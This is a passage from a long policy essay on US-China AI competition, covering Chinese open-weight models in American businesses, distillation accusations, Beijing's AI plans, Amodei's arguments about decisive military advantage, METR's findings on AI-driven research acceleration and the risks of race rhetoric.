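The committees concluded that American businesses already use Chinese models widely, that much of this use is hard to track, and that the United States lacks a competitive open alternative. In the ranking they relied on, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese models. The Anysphere case is good evidence that use can stay hidden, but the three cases, which the committees called "illustrative, not exhaustive", cannot establish how widespread it is.

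### The dispute over distillation

The committees also concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models. According to Just Security, OpenAI told the Select Committee in February 2026 that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions. The same month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude.

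Distillation affects the price of Chinese models as well as their quality. In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI call DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of data obtained through distillation. If the agencies are right, these models are cheap partly because American developers unwillingly bore some of the cost of developing them.

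American companies also openly sell training data to Chinese labs. The committees cited a Forbes report that US data-labeling firms earn about $500 million a year from these sales, but had not confirmed the figure.

On July 21, 2026, Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's enterprise business, denied that the company had made Kimi K3 by distilling existing models. Huang credited Moonshot's own inventions, including a training method said to get as much from 20 trillion tokens of text as training normally gets from 40 trillion. Dean Ball of OpenAI, who criticized the release, accepted that distillation could not explain K3's performance, according to 李.

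The Trump administration accused Moonshot of illegally using Anthropic's technology. China replied that its AI sector had progressed independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). Researchers outside the dispute said the accusation lacked evidence, as Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*.

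Both sides could be partly right. Huang denied that K3 was a copy, but Moonshot could still have trained it on some of Claude's answers. The September advisory asserts that Moonshot trained K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. But Anthropic released Fable 5 only the month before Moonshot announced K3. Unless Moonshot had earlier access, Fable's answers could have influenced only the last weeks of training. They might have made K3 better at programming, but most of its abilities must have come from other sources.

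In September Anthropic also accused Moonshot of sending some Kimi customers' questions to Claude and passing on the answers. Anthropic counted nearly 300,000 such requests in ten days, as 林 (2026) reported in *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑*. One came from an engineer at a large Chinese state company and contained internal code and working login credentials. 金融界's *偷把用户请求转接Claude？* (2026) gives distillation totals of more than 23 million exchanges by Moonshot between May and July and over 12.1 million by DeepSeek in 14 days of July.

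Moonshot declined to comment, and DeepSeek did not answer a question Bloomberg sent outside office hours. China's commerce ministry had already called the US agencies' distillation charges groundless and accused Washington of trying to monopolize the industry. Anthropic competes with both companies, and outsiders cannot inspect its account records. Its head of threat research, Jacob Klein, told Bloomberg that Anthropic also uses distillation to improve its own models, but objected to competitors doing it without permission. American companies were building on Moonshot's weights that summer, and if the September accusation is accurate, Moonshot was also relying on an American model to answer some of its customers.

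### The comparison with Huawei and DJI

The chairmen compare Chinese AI models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small rural carriers kept buying it because it was affordable and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to remove it. The chairmen describe a similar pattern with DJI, whose cheap drones became common among police forces, farmers and power companies before the government restricted new foreign models in December 2025.

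Models have spread in much the same way, and they are harder to trace than hardware. An inspector can find a Huawei radio on a tower, but nobody could have identified Composer 2's origin from Cursor's website. Even a company that builds on a renamed model may not know its origin.

The comparison with Huawei is much weaker on the cost of removal. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports the chairmen's warning that removing entrenched Chinese models would take several years and cost taxpayers billions. But DoorDash told them that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, and that it could switch most other uses almost immediately. Many companies could make such changes at the same time, without sending crews to cell towers. Finding all the hidden copies would take longer, so the chairmen's proposal for an ingredients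 list of AI models is more relevant than the price of the Huawei program.

The main lasting disadvantage would be a more expensive or weaker replacement. Chinese experts quoted in the Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026) said that political pressure on DoorDash would raise costs for American companies and consumers. That argument serves Beijing's interests, but the House committees' findings about price support it.

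Carriers still depended on Huawei for spare parts and software updates after buying its equipment, but a company that has downloaded a Chinese model needs nothing more from China to keep it running.

### Where leverage could come from

Nobody in China can recall or switch off the copies of Qwen on Airbnb's American servers, so any leverage would have to come from something Airbnb still wants from a Chinese company.

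The next version is the most valuable thing a developer could withhold. Alibaba kept the weights of Qwen4-Max private, and China's commerce ministry has discussed restricting foreign access to the strongest models. Airbnb could keep using its old Qwen model, though that model would fall further behind each month. But a company that switched from Kimi K3.1 Pro to the best American open-weight model in early December 2026 would have lost only about three months of progress. It could also pay more for a closed American model without losing any progress.

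Licenses give developers similar leverage over future business. Some now require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security. A developer could refuse to sign one with a company that had offended Beijing. But a new license for a later version does not take away a model the company already has, and the developer would probably have to sue abroad to enforce the old license.

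A hosted service gives its developer much more direct power, since the developer can cut off a customer at once. Customers may come to rely on hosting as models grow. Brookings notes that recent Chinese models are reaching several trillion parameters, and *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) estimates that the hardware to run the most capable open models at full capacity costs millions of dollars. Even so, a company outside China can host the same weights, and switching to it mostly means changing a few settings and testing the results. According to Fortune, the start-up Lindy reportedly abandoned Anthropic's tools for DeepSeek's V4 models. Lindy could presumably switch away from DeepSeek too.

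Technical standards could deepen dependence on Chinese models if developers' tools and chips worked well only with those models, but there is little sign of this yet. The Wire China reports that Thinking Machines Lab, an American start-up, released a tool for customizing open models that includes eight Qwen models. The tool makes Qwen convenient to use, but its users can pick other models.

The work of switching models is a more realistic obstacle. A company that has spent months adapting Qwen can reuse its training examples, but it has to repeat the training and testing on a new model. Its engineers also know Qwen's weaknesses and would have to learn those of the new model. Using several suppliers reduces this work. ciw.news reports that Airbnb uses 13 models from companies including OpenAI, Google and Alibaba.

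A single company, then, would need months at worst to switch away from Chinese models. The danger would be greater if cheap Chinese models drove other open-weight developers out of the market. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies told Smalley that China was using state policy and capital to kill competition in this way. If that succeeded, a company cut off from new Chinese models could turn only to closed models, whose developers could charge more.

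### State strategy or ordinary business

The House committees call open release "a deliberate PRC strategy to expand global dependence". They cite an instruction from China's State Council to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", which is good evidence that Beijing wants foreigners to use Chinese models. They also quote researchers at a state academy who described combining cheap technology exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". That phrase is closer to an admission of the aim the committees allege, but researchers at state institutions do not necessarily speak for the government or the companies.

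Ordinary business reasons could also explain these releases. A little-known start-up in Hangzhou cannot easily persuade foreign companies to trust its servers, but it can let them test its model on their own servers. RAND found that visits to Chinese chatbot sites rose by 460% in the two months after DeepSeek published R1. According to Webster, this attention helps start-ups find investors and recruits.

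Chinese companies also publish their models' weights because chips are scarce. As Webster points out, they struggle to serve users and train their next models at the same time. Within 48 hours of releasing Kimi K3, Moonshot had so many requests that it stopped accepting new consumer subscriptions. Publishing the weights lets customers run the model on somebody else's chips. Doing so can also bring in business later, for instance if companies that like Qwen buy cloud services from Alibaba.

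The Chinese government permits these releases. Webster argues that it could stop them, so it must have judged the risks of models such as Kimi K3 acceptable. But Webster also thinks Beijing has not decided how to balance openness against control. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for encouraging "open source and openness", a phrase Chinese planners were already using in 2017, before modern language models existed. He also called for AI to remain secure and controllable.

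The recent moves toward paid licenses and closed models could reflect either a government strategy or ordinary business. A government trying to create dependence would want developers to give models away and then tighten the terms, but so would a software company that offers a free version to win paying customers. State funding that required a developer to keep releasing weights, at a loss and against its commercial interest, would be much stronger evidence of a government strategy. The committees describe subsidies and state investments that help developers bear their losses, but do not show that this money carries such a requirement.

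## Why a lead by a state-aligned developer is feared

The commercial leverage that worries the House committees depends on foreigners choosing Chinese models. The worry about leadership would remain even if nobody abroad downloaded one, because the party-state might still gain if a company in Beijing built an AI that could outperform whole research institutes.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential version of this argument in June 2024. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his manuscript *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, would provide "a decisive economic and military advantage". He thought AI could match people at most mental work as early as 2027. Kannegieter (2024) replied in Lawfare that the assumptions behind this timetable needed more scrutiny.

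The most prominent advocate of this view now is Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he imagines powerful AI as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". If one country's military owned such a force and others had nothing like it, he writes, that country would outsmart the others at every turn, as humans would in a war with mice.

The argument has four premises:

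1. AI may become decisive for military, economic and political power.
2. A lead in AI may last, or even widen.
3. The party-state could direct whichever Chinese company led.
4. It would use the lead in ways that democracies have reason to fear.

CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026) shares this view of the party-state but objects to the focus on who is ahead, and recommends judging Chinese systems by what they can do. A model that could run a cyber campaign by itself would threaten the United States even if an American model were better. According to the paper, rankings make policymakers complacent when the American lead grows and defeatist when it shrinks.

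Some of the people making these arguments have money at stake. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and wants Washington to keep advanced chips from them. Chhabra (2025) told the Senate on Anthropic's behalf that access to those chips and to chipmaking tools was the most significant controllable factor in whether the CCP closes the gap. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow, and was telling investors about a possible $30 trillion market as it prepared to sell shares. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) noted that Aschenbrenner became an AI investor, and he gains if others come to believe that AI will be enormously powerful.

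These interests are a reason to be careful with claims that only Anthropic can check, but they do not make the argument wrong. Anthropic has given up some business by refusing to serve companies whose majority owners are in China.

### Cyber and military advantage

The evidence is strongest for hacking. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected partners in April 2026, can find unknown software flaws and combine them into an attack. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the CCP could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure. Even a short lead could allow lasting damage, because an intruder who gets in before anyone else knows of a flaw can leave a hidden way back in. A model that is a few months behind can also lack a skill entirely. In the July 2026 Chrome tests, for example, Kimi K3 never managed the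 most serious kind of attack, while the top American models often did.

But defenders can use the same models. With Mythos Preview, Firefox's developers fixed more security flaws in one month than in all of 2025. A cyber lead is therefore most dangerous when the other side has no comparable model or is slow to install security updates.

Military conquest is a more speculative fear. Amodei describes swarms of millions or billions of armed drones that could defeat any army, and an AI strategist, a "virtual Bismarck", that would advise a government on war and diplomacy. Anthropic expects that a government could field a new model's abilities "in weeks, not years". That is plausible for software, such as a program that chooses targets for drones an army already has, but a government would still have to build and supply the swarms.

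Bauschard (2026) argues in *The Race to What?* that Amodei treats the ability of models as decisive, neglects manufacturing, energy, minerals, logistics and alliances, and never explains how a small advantage in a model becomes military domination. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* likewise warns against fixating on what gives the United States its lead today and overlooking how China will use its own strengths.

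Amodei expects powerful AI to speed up the design and manufacture of weapons too. It might, but building a factory takes much longer than copying a model. That delay offers democracies only limited reassurance, because China's enormous industrial base would make its army better placed than most to turn a lead in models into equipment. Anthropic also warns that China could make up for weaker models by adopting AI faster.

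An AI strategist would need good judgment, which is harder to train than programming because no software can check the answer. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked models to design new tests for its researchers, and its staff found none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. So a model's success at programming is weak evidence that it could plan strategy better than a foreign ministry.

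Amodei doubts that a country could rely on its own or its allies' nuclear weapons to deter an invasion by an AI-equipped army. AI might locate nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons, or disable the satellites that detect a launch. A hostile power might instead take control through surveillance and propaganda, without giving its victim a clear moment to threaten a nuclear response. Or it might gamble that nobody would answer a drone invasion with nuclear weapons.

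Amodei concedes that nuclear deterrence may still work. Disabling an arsenal would be the hardest way for AI to defeat it, since a single surviving submarine could destroy several cities. Betting that an opponent's nuclear threats are a bluff requires no technical breakthrough, because governments have always had to wonder whether such threats were serious. That bet would be a particular danger for Taiwan, which has no nuclear weapons of its own.

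Economic power would take longer to build. Amodei thinks powerful AI might let an economy grow 10% to 20% a year. If one country's economy grew 10% a year and another's grew 3%, the first would nearly double relative to the second in ten years, and the faster-growing country could afford a much larger army. But this assumes the slower country could neither buy nor copy the AI behind the growth.

These fears all depend on AI becoming much more capable than it is now. Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, expects that to happen if present trends continue for another year or two. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) examines how such AI would affect competition between the United States and China, but does not assess whether or when it will arrive.

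### Rule without citizens' cooperation

Dictators have always needed many people to carry out their orders, including soldiers willing to fire on a crowd and police willing to arrest their neighbors. When enough of them refuse, the regime can fall. Amodei fears that AI would remove this limit. A powerful model could read a whole country's messages and list everyone who disagreed with the government, including people who had never said so openly. Armed drones could then follow the people on the list. If AI also did most of the country's work, the rulers would depend less on the labor and taxes of the people they mistreated.

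China has already built parts of such a system. Anthropic points to Xinjiang, where security agencies combine facial recognition, biometric records and monitoring of communications. More capable models would make that system cheaper to run and better at analyzing the data it collects.

But the party-state doesn't need to lead the world in AI to monitor its citizens. A model eight months behind the frontier may be good enough when those citizens have no powerful AI of their own. Amodei accepts that AI-enabled totalitarianism may be the default outcome within China, and an American lead would do little for the people living under it.

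A chip shortage might help people in China more than weaker models would, because reading the messages of 1.4 billion people takes a huge amount of computing, however good the model is. Anthropic cites an estimate that all the chips Huawei makes in 2026 will have only 4% of the total processing power of Nvidia's.

Rulers would still need engineers to run the data centers, and the officials who controlled the AI could turn it against the leader. AI might reduce the number of people whose loyalty matters from millions to thousands, which would make a popular uprising much harder but leave a palace coup possible.

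### Values fixed for the long term

Dictatorships usually end because the ruler dies, the officials quarrel, the economy fails or the country loses a war. The most extreme fear is that AI would prevent so many of these outcomes that a regime could last indefinitely. Amodei writes of rulers using AI to "permanently steal" people's freedom, and describes two ways it could happen. One state might get so far ahead that it could impose a dictatorship on the whole world. Or, even if no state had a lead, several powers with strong AI might be unable to defeat one another, and each might use it to crush dissent at home.

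Fixing a society's values for generations would also require AI that reliably kept those values as new models replaced old ones. Present methods are nowhere near that reliable. In the experiment by Naseh and colleagues, for example, censorship meant only for the topic of Taiwan spread to other topics. A government that tried to build a permanent order on such methods could easily end up with AI that behaved in unintended ways.

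Anthropic also claims, more modestly, that the political systems that build the most advanced AI will shape the rules and norms for its use. This is easier to believe but less alarming, since other governments can write laws for their own markets and change them later.

### Whether a lead would last

Many of these dangers would be much smaller if rivals caught up within weeks. Amodei fears a "runaway advantage", in which each generation of AI helps build the next and the leader keeps moving further ahead. In September 2026, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI had become better at building AI.

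METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI development. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on models, computing and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

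The estimate is uncertain. The main calculation gave a speed-up of 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable ways of analyzing the benchmarks gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR acknowledged that much of this evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

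Even a firm finding that Anthropic has doubled its pace wouldn't show that its lead over China is growing. The lead grows only if Anthropic speeds up more than Chinese developers do, and METR did not study them. Chinese developers also use AI to write code, though they have fewer chips to run it on and no access to models that American companies use only internally.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks AI improving AI into three steps. Better models do more research work. That work adds to the total research effort, which also depends on having enough computers for experiments. The extra effort then produces better models. Progress can keep accelerating with a fixed supply of chips only if the whole loop is strong enough. Davidson thinks METR's findings show that the first step is much stronger than he had believed, and that they rule out the view that a shortage of computing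 would prevent any large speed-up, though a shortage could still slow progress later. He thinks an "intelligence explosion", in which AI progress accelerates until it reaches superintelligence, is far from inevitable.

Limits on computing power would hinder a leading Chinese developer more than a leading American one. Anthropic argues that companies with more chips can run more experiments and so discover better methods, which turns their computing advantage into a durable lead. By that reasoning, the runaway process currently favors the United States. A Chinese developer would have to overtake American companies while using far fewer chips, and then stay ahead of them.

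Rapid copying makes it hard for any developer to keep a lead. Chinese models have stayed only months behind American ones, despite the American advantage in chips. Aschenbrenner predicted, according to Axios, that American companies would leak key breakthroughs to the CCP within 12 to 24 months. If secrets are that hard to keep, a leading Chinese developer would presumably lose some too, and Chinese companies often publish their models' weights.

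A leader could make copying harder by keeping its best model private, because rivals need access to a model to distill it. Anthropic thinks the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if it stopped distillation and enforced tighter chip controls. The record so far supports the view that copying keeps leads short. But most of that record predates the acceleration METR measured, so it is not a reliable guide to what would happen if AI took over much of the research.

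### What a lag of a few months could mean

A lag of a fixed number of months matters more when AI is improving quickly. METR measures progress by a model's time horizon: the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that this horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. If a rival follows the leader's path *L* months later, and the horizon doubles every *D* months, the leader's horizon is longer by a factor of

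$$2^{L/D}$$

If time horizons double every 3.6 months, the eight-month lag that CAISI measured for DeepSeek V4 Pro corresponds to a factor of about 4.7, and the four-month lag it measured for GLM-5.2's hacking ability corresponds to a factor of about 2.2. The best public models have horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's newer and harder tasks. A rival to such a model would have a horizon of about 6 hours if it were eight months behind and about 12.5 hours if it were four months behind.

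If the horizon doubled only every 7.2 months, an eight-month lag would mean a 2.2-fold gap in horizon instead of a 4.7-fold one. So when progress speeds up, a country that stays the same number of months behind can still fall further behind in ability.

The calculation assumes that Chinese and American models follow the same curve, that the doubling time stays constant, and that a lag found on CAISI's tests also applies to METR's tasks. The doubling time seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the estimates of how long people need for each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10%. That would put the eight-month factor between 4.1 and 5.5. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but an error that affected both models equally would cancel out of the comparison. ErnestScribbler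 could not test whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which might change the doubling time.

The practical meaning of a factor of 4.7 is less clear. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* goes further and argues that benchmarks can show which model is better but not how many times better. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers.

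How much power a longer horizon gives a developer therefore depends on how long the task is. Suppose a cyberattack would take a skilled person 20 hours. A model with a 27-hour horizon would succeed more than half the time, while one with a 6-hour horizon would usually fail, so the leader would have a real advantage until the rival caught up. If the attack took two hours, both models could usually do it, and the lag would hardly matter.

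### Whether the party-state could direct the leader

The party-state can already demand a developer's data, stop its staff from traveling and block its sale. CNAS argues that the party-state tolerates no independent centers of power. A company with the world's most powerful AI would be one, so officials would have strong reason to bring it under closer control.

However, officials who can forbid a company from releasing a model still cannot order it to make a breakthrough. Heavy interference might drive talented people out of the field, even if they could not leave the country. Officials might also fail to recognize an important advance until the company had published it. Moonshot and DeepSeek have commercial reasons to publish their weights, and any lead they gain will not last long if anyone can download their models.

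The party-state could benefit from a company's research without running it. It could take a copy of the finished model and forbid the company to publish the weights. The commerce ministry's talks with developers in the summer of 2026 showed that officials already take an interest in models before their release. The premise that the state could benefit from a company's lead is better supported than the claim that leads last, as long as it means that the state would have access to a powerful model, not that it would direct the company skillfully.

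### Whether it would use a lead against democracies

Anthropic bases its case on what the party-state already does with AI, including censoring speech, repressing minorities and hacking foreign governments and companies. It also reports that the Chinese military has used DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles, and that exports of Chinese surveillance technology have helped autocrats elsewhere stifle dissent.

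Repression at home is weak evidence of plans for conquest abroad. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* calls Amodei's reasoning strange because he cites the nature of China's government to justify arming the United States, yet concedes that the Chinese people are the most likely victims. On this view, other countries should worry about how aggressive a government is toward them, and many autocracies leave their neighbors alone. Beijing's aims for AI are a separate and disputed question.

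The objection is a good answer to the claim that an autocracy with powerful AI would naturally try to rule the world, but a weaker answer to more limited fears. Chinese hacking and exports of surveillance technology already affect people in other countries, and more capable AI would probably make both easier. Taiwan has the strongest reason to worry, because Beijing claims the island as its territory. Even if Beijing has no wider ambitions now, its intentions could change much faster than a rival could regain a lost lead.

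### The danger of concentrated power in the United States

The tools Amodei fears in the Chinese government's hands would work just as well for the US government. He ranks the CCP as the most worrying actor and democracies with advanced AI second, ahead of both AI companies and other undemocratic countries with large data centers. Democracies have laws against using the army against their own citizens, but in practice those laws also depend on soldiers and officials refusing illegal orders. Amodei worries that one person or a small group could command a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

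A company could also become too powerful. AI companies have the models, the data centers and the expertise, and some are in daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of people, whom they could try to influence. Amodei, who heads such a company, admits that it is awkward for him to raise this danger. Karpf thinks people who take Amodei's warnings seriously should respond by giving him less power. Bauschard asks why anyone should expect the United States to stay in control of an AI strong enough to make factories, energy and alliances irrelevant.

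Amodei proposes arming democracies with AI while limiting how they use it. He would rule out domestic mass surveillance and propaganda, and he suggests that branches of government other than the executive could help oversee autonomous weapons. He also wants the public to watch AI companies closely.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was an early test of such limits. Anthropic kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, but the courts disagreed about whether the government had punished it unlawfully. The bans existed because Anthropic insisted on them, and the government could look for a supplier that didn't.

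Competition among American developers also provides some protection, because no single company controls all the best models. A government takeover of the field would weaken that protection. According to Axios, Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence to become the country's most important national defense project, which would leave very few people in control of the most capable AI.

This weakens the case for the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic wants for the United States, though it doesn't make a Chinese lead any safer. Anthropic argues that a large lead would leave more room for safety work and make it easier to engage China on safety. But if American safeguards failed during those months, no other country would have comparable AI to resist with. Spreading advanced AI among several countries would reduce that risk, but it would also produce the outcome Amodei also fears, in which each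 government is strong enough to keep the others out and free to oppress its own people.

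## What Beijing wants from AI and whether there is a race

How worrying a Chinese lead would be depends partly on what the party-state wants from AI. Beijing has published a good deal on the subject since 2017, most of it about economic growth.

### The official plans

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*. It aimed for China to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025, and become the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) called the plan China's central document on AI. Webster notes that the plan appeared a few days after the Google paper that led to modern language models.

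The plan also set a target of a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan by 2030. In July 2026 Xi Jinping announced that China's "core smart economy industries" were worth at least that much. If the two categories are the same, China reached the target four years early. But their names differ, and officials can meet a target by broadening what they count.

The "AI Plus" policy, which the State Council issued in August 2025, calls for using AI in research, industry, consumer products, public services and government. Its best-known targets are for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. A country could meet both targets with models well behind the frontier.

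China's current five-year plan, its fifteenth, runs from 2026 to 2030. The CCP leadership's proposals for it, published in October 2025, endorsed AI Plus and called for China to lead in industrial uses of AI. They also called for "extraordinary measures" in a few basic technologies, including chips. China would need its own chips both to put AI in every factory and to build the world's most powerful model, so the chip effort does not show which aim comes first.

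### Xi's speech in Shanghai

Xi spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on July 17, 2026. In the official English version, *Full text* (Xi, 2026), he first urged countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". He then asked them to keep AI "secure and controllable", with laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. His other two points were respect for different cultures and a larger role for the United Nations. Near the end he called for constantly improving measures to "forestall loss of control".

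Xi did not mention superhuman AI or overtaking the United States, and he said AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country". He did express an ambition for China to take a leading role in setting global AI standards, Zheng (2026) reported in *China narrows AI gap, challenges US influence*.

AI safety researchers noticed the phrase about loss of control because they use it for AI that escapes human direction. Matt Sheehan, whom Webster cites, pointed out that "control" has a broader meaning in Chinese policy. It could also refer to the party's control over information. But Xi also called for AI to stay "always under human control", which is harder to read as a reference to censorship.

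### What such texts can show

Published plans are good evidence of what Beijing wants officials and companies to work on. *Forum*, an account of the conference by Stanford's DigiChina project, describes the leaders' speeches as signals of broad ambitions that companies interpret and may benefit from following. Similarly, a mayor who reads the AI Plus targets knows that a project to automate local factories will please Beijing.

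The same texts are much weaker evidence about military plans or aims that Beijing would rather hide. Xi was speaking to foreign guests and hoped to win over many of their governments, so the fact that he didn't mention superhuman AI does not prove that nobody in the government is pursuing it.

Xi asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, a criticism of American chip controls. Three months later, his own ministries proposed export controls on AI, partly on security grounds. The warning about loss of control has so far had little effect on the rules developers must satisfy. Loss of control is not among the 31 risks in the chatbot standard, though the committee behind the standard discusses it in a separate, voluntary framework.

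### Wide use or the frontier

One group of analysts takes the plans largely at face value. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese industrial policy, has described Beijing's approach as focused more on practical uses across the economy than on artificial general intelligence. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, goes further in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), arguing that the supposed race between the United States and China for global dominance is largely a Western story. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a similar argument that "a race needs at least two competitors trying to win" and that the real race to general intelligence is mainly among American companies.

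China's chip purchases offer some support for this view. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November 2026 that Chinese companies had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the best chip they can buy with a license, because China was trying to build its own. A government rushing to reach superhuman AI would presumably want every good chip it could get. However, Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests in Washington that September. Beijing may simply be preparing for a long competition in which it cannot rely on American suppliers.

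Other evidence suggests that China also wants frontier AI. Alibaba's main goal is artificial general intelligence, and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has long said the same of his company. State investors took a much larger share of DeepSeek's second funding round than of its first. The state-owned Bank of China has announced 1 trillion yuan of investment in AI. Officials also treat leading researchers as a security asset, since staff at private firms now need approval to travel abroad.

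Each of these facts has a less dramatic explanation. The companies have their own ambitions, which help attract investors and staff. The Bank of China's money can go to robots and data centers as well as the leading labs. A government might guard its engineers because they are valuable to the economy, whatever it believes about superhuman AI.

The two aims are also compatible, because a better model is more useful in a factory. The evidence fits a government that puts wide use first while funding and protecting companies that want to reach the frontier. A state-run push to the frontier would probably concentrate scarce chips in one or two labs and keep the best models secret. But in late 2026 several Chinese developers were competing for chips and customers, and Moonshot was still publishing the weights of its best model. This evidence would not reveal a secret military program, although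 one large enough to compete at the frontier would need chips that are scarce in China.

By the end of 2026, "fiction" is too strong a word for the AI race between China and the United States, whatever its merits in 2025. Chinese and American companies are trying to outdo each other, and both governments care who wins. The claim that only the West talks of a race is also out of date. In September 2026, according to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators attributed Washington's interest in talks to fear that Beijing was gaining the upper hand. There is still little evidence that Beijing is racing to build superhuman AI before anyone else.

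### Why Beijing still permits open releases

Open releases are hard to reconcile with a secret sprint, but they are also surprising from a government so attached to control. Webster thinks Beijing has yet to settle the balance between openness and security, and connects Xi's pairing of the two to Xi's 2014 statement that development is the foundation of security and security a precondition of development. China's generative AI rules likewise require "equal emphasis" on development and security.

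China has benefited considerably from its AI models so far. DeepSeek's success made people abroad realize that Chinese AI was closer to the frontier than they had believed, and it probably surprised many officials in Beijing too. Cheap open models also undercut American developers' prices, which may appeal to Chinese leaders who resent Washington's chip controls.

Webster considers whether Beijing might change its mind because dissidents could use an open model to get around censorship and organize a revolt. He thinks officials are confident that they could stop such an attempt. Anyone who wants to reach large numbers of people in China has to pass several identity checks on monitored platforms. If discontent became strong enough to overwhelm the police, Webster argues, the party would be in danger with or without AI.

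He takes the risk of cyberattacks on Chinese targets more seriously. Mark Witzke of the University of California San Diego made a similar point to Shen (2026) in July. He said that as open models approached the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos, China might decide, as the United States had, that they were too dangerous to release.

Events that autumn partly tested this prediction. By September Zhipu's newest open-weight model was reportedly about as good as Mythos Preview at building cyberattacks, yet Beijing's draft export controls in October still favored open releases. In November Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, with its hacking abilities deliberately limited. Beijing may therefore prefer having developers remove dangerous abilities to ending open releases, though it is not known whether officials asked Moonshot to limit the model. A serious attack on a Chinese bank or power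 grid could still change Beijing's approach.

### How talk of a race could add to the danger

American politicians of both parties describe AI as a contest with China. A congressional advisory commission proposed in 2024 that the government fund a Manhattan Project-like program to develop artificial general intelligence. The Trump administration put "Winning the Race" in the title of its 2025 AI plan. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which collects these examples, does not accept that the two countries were yet in such a race, and argues that starting one would be a mistake.

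Some fear that talk of an AI race could make everyone less safe. A developer that expects to lose its lead has less time for testing, and lawmakers who also worry about falling behind are reluctant to require more. The US and Chinese governments then become more suspicious, and each sees the other's chip factories and research programs as preparations for domination. That makes an agreement to slow down harder to reach, because each side would have to let the other inspect laboratories it now regards as military secrets.

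*The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) warned that a race would make technical precautions and cooperation between research groups less likely, whether the race was real or "a mere narrative". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that China could join a race because Americans insist that it has already started.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that arms-race language has weakened American AI policy. It cites a May 2025 Senate hearing where Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Maria Cantwell both spoke of beating China, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked for regulation "that does not slow us down". OpenAI has also argued that limits on its use of copyrighted material would hurt the United States in the race.

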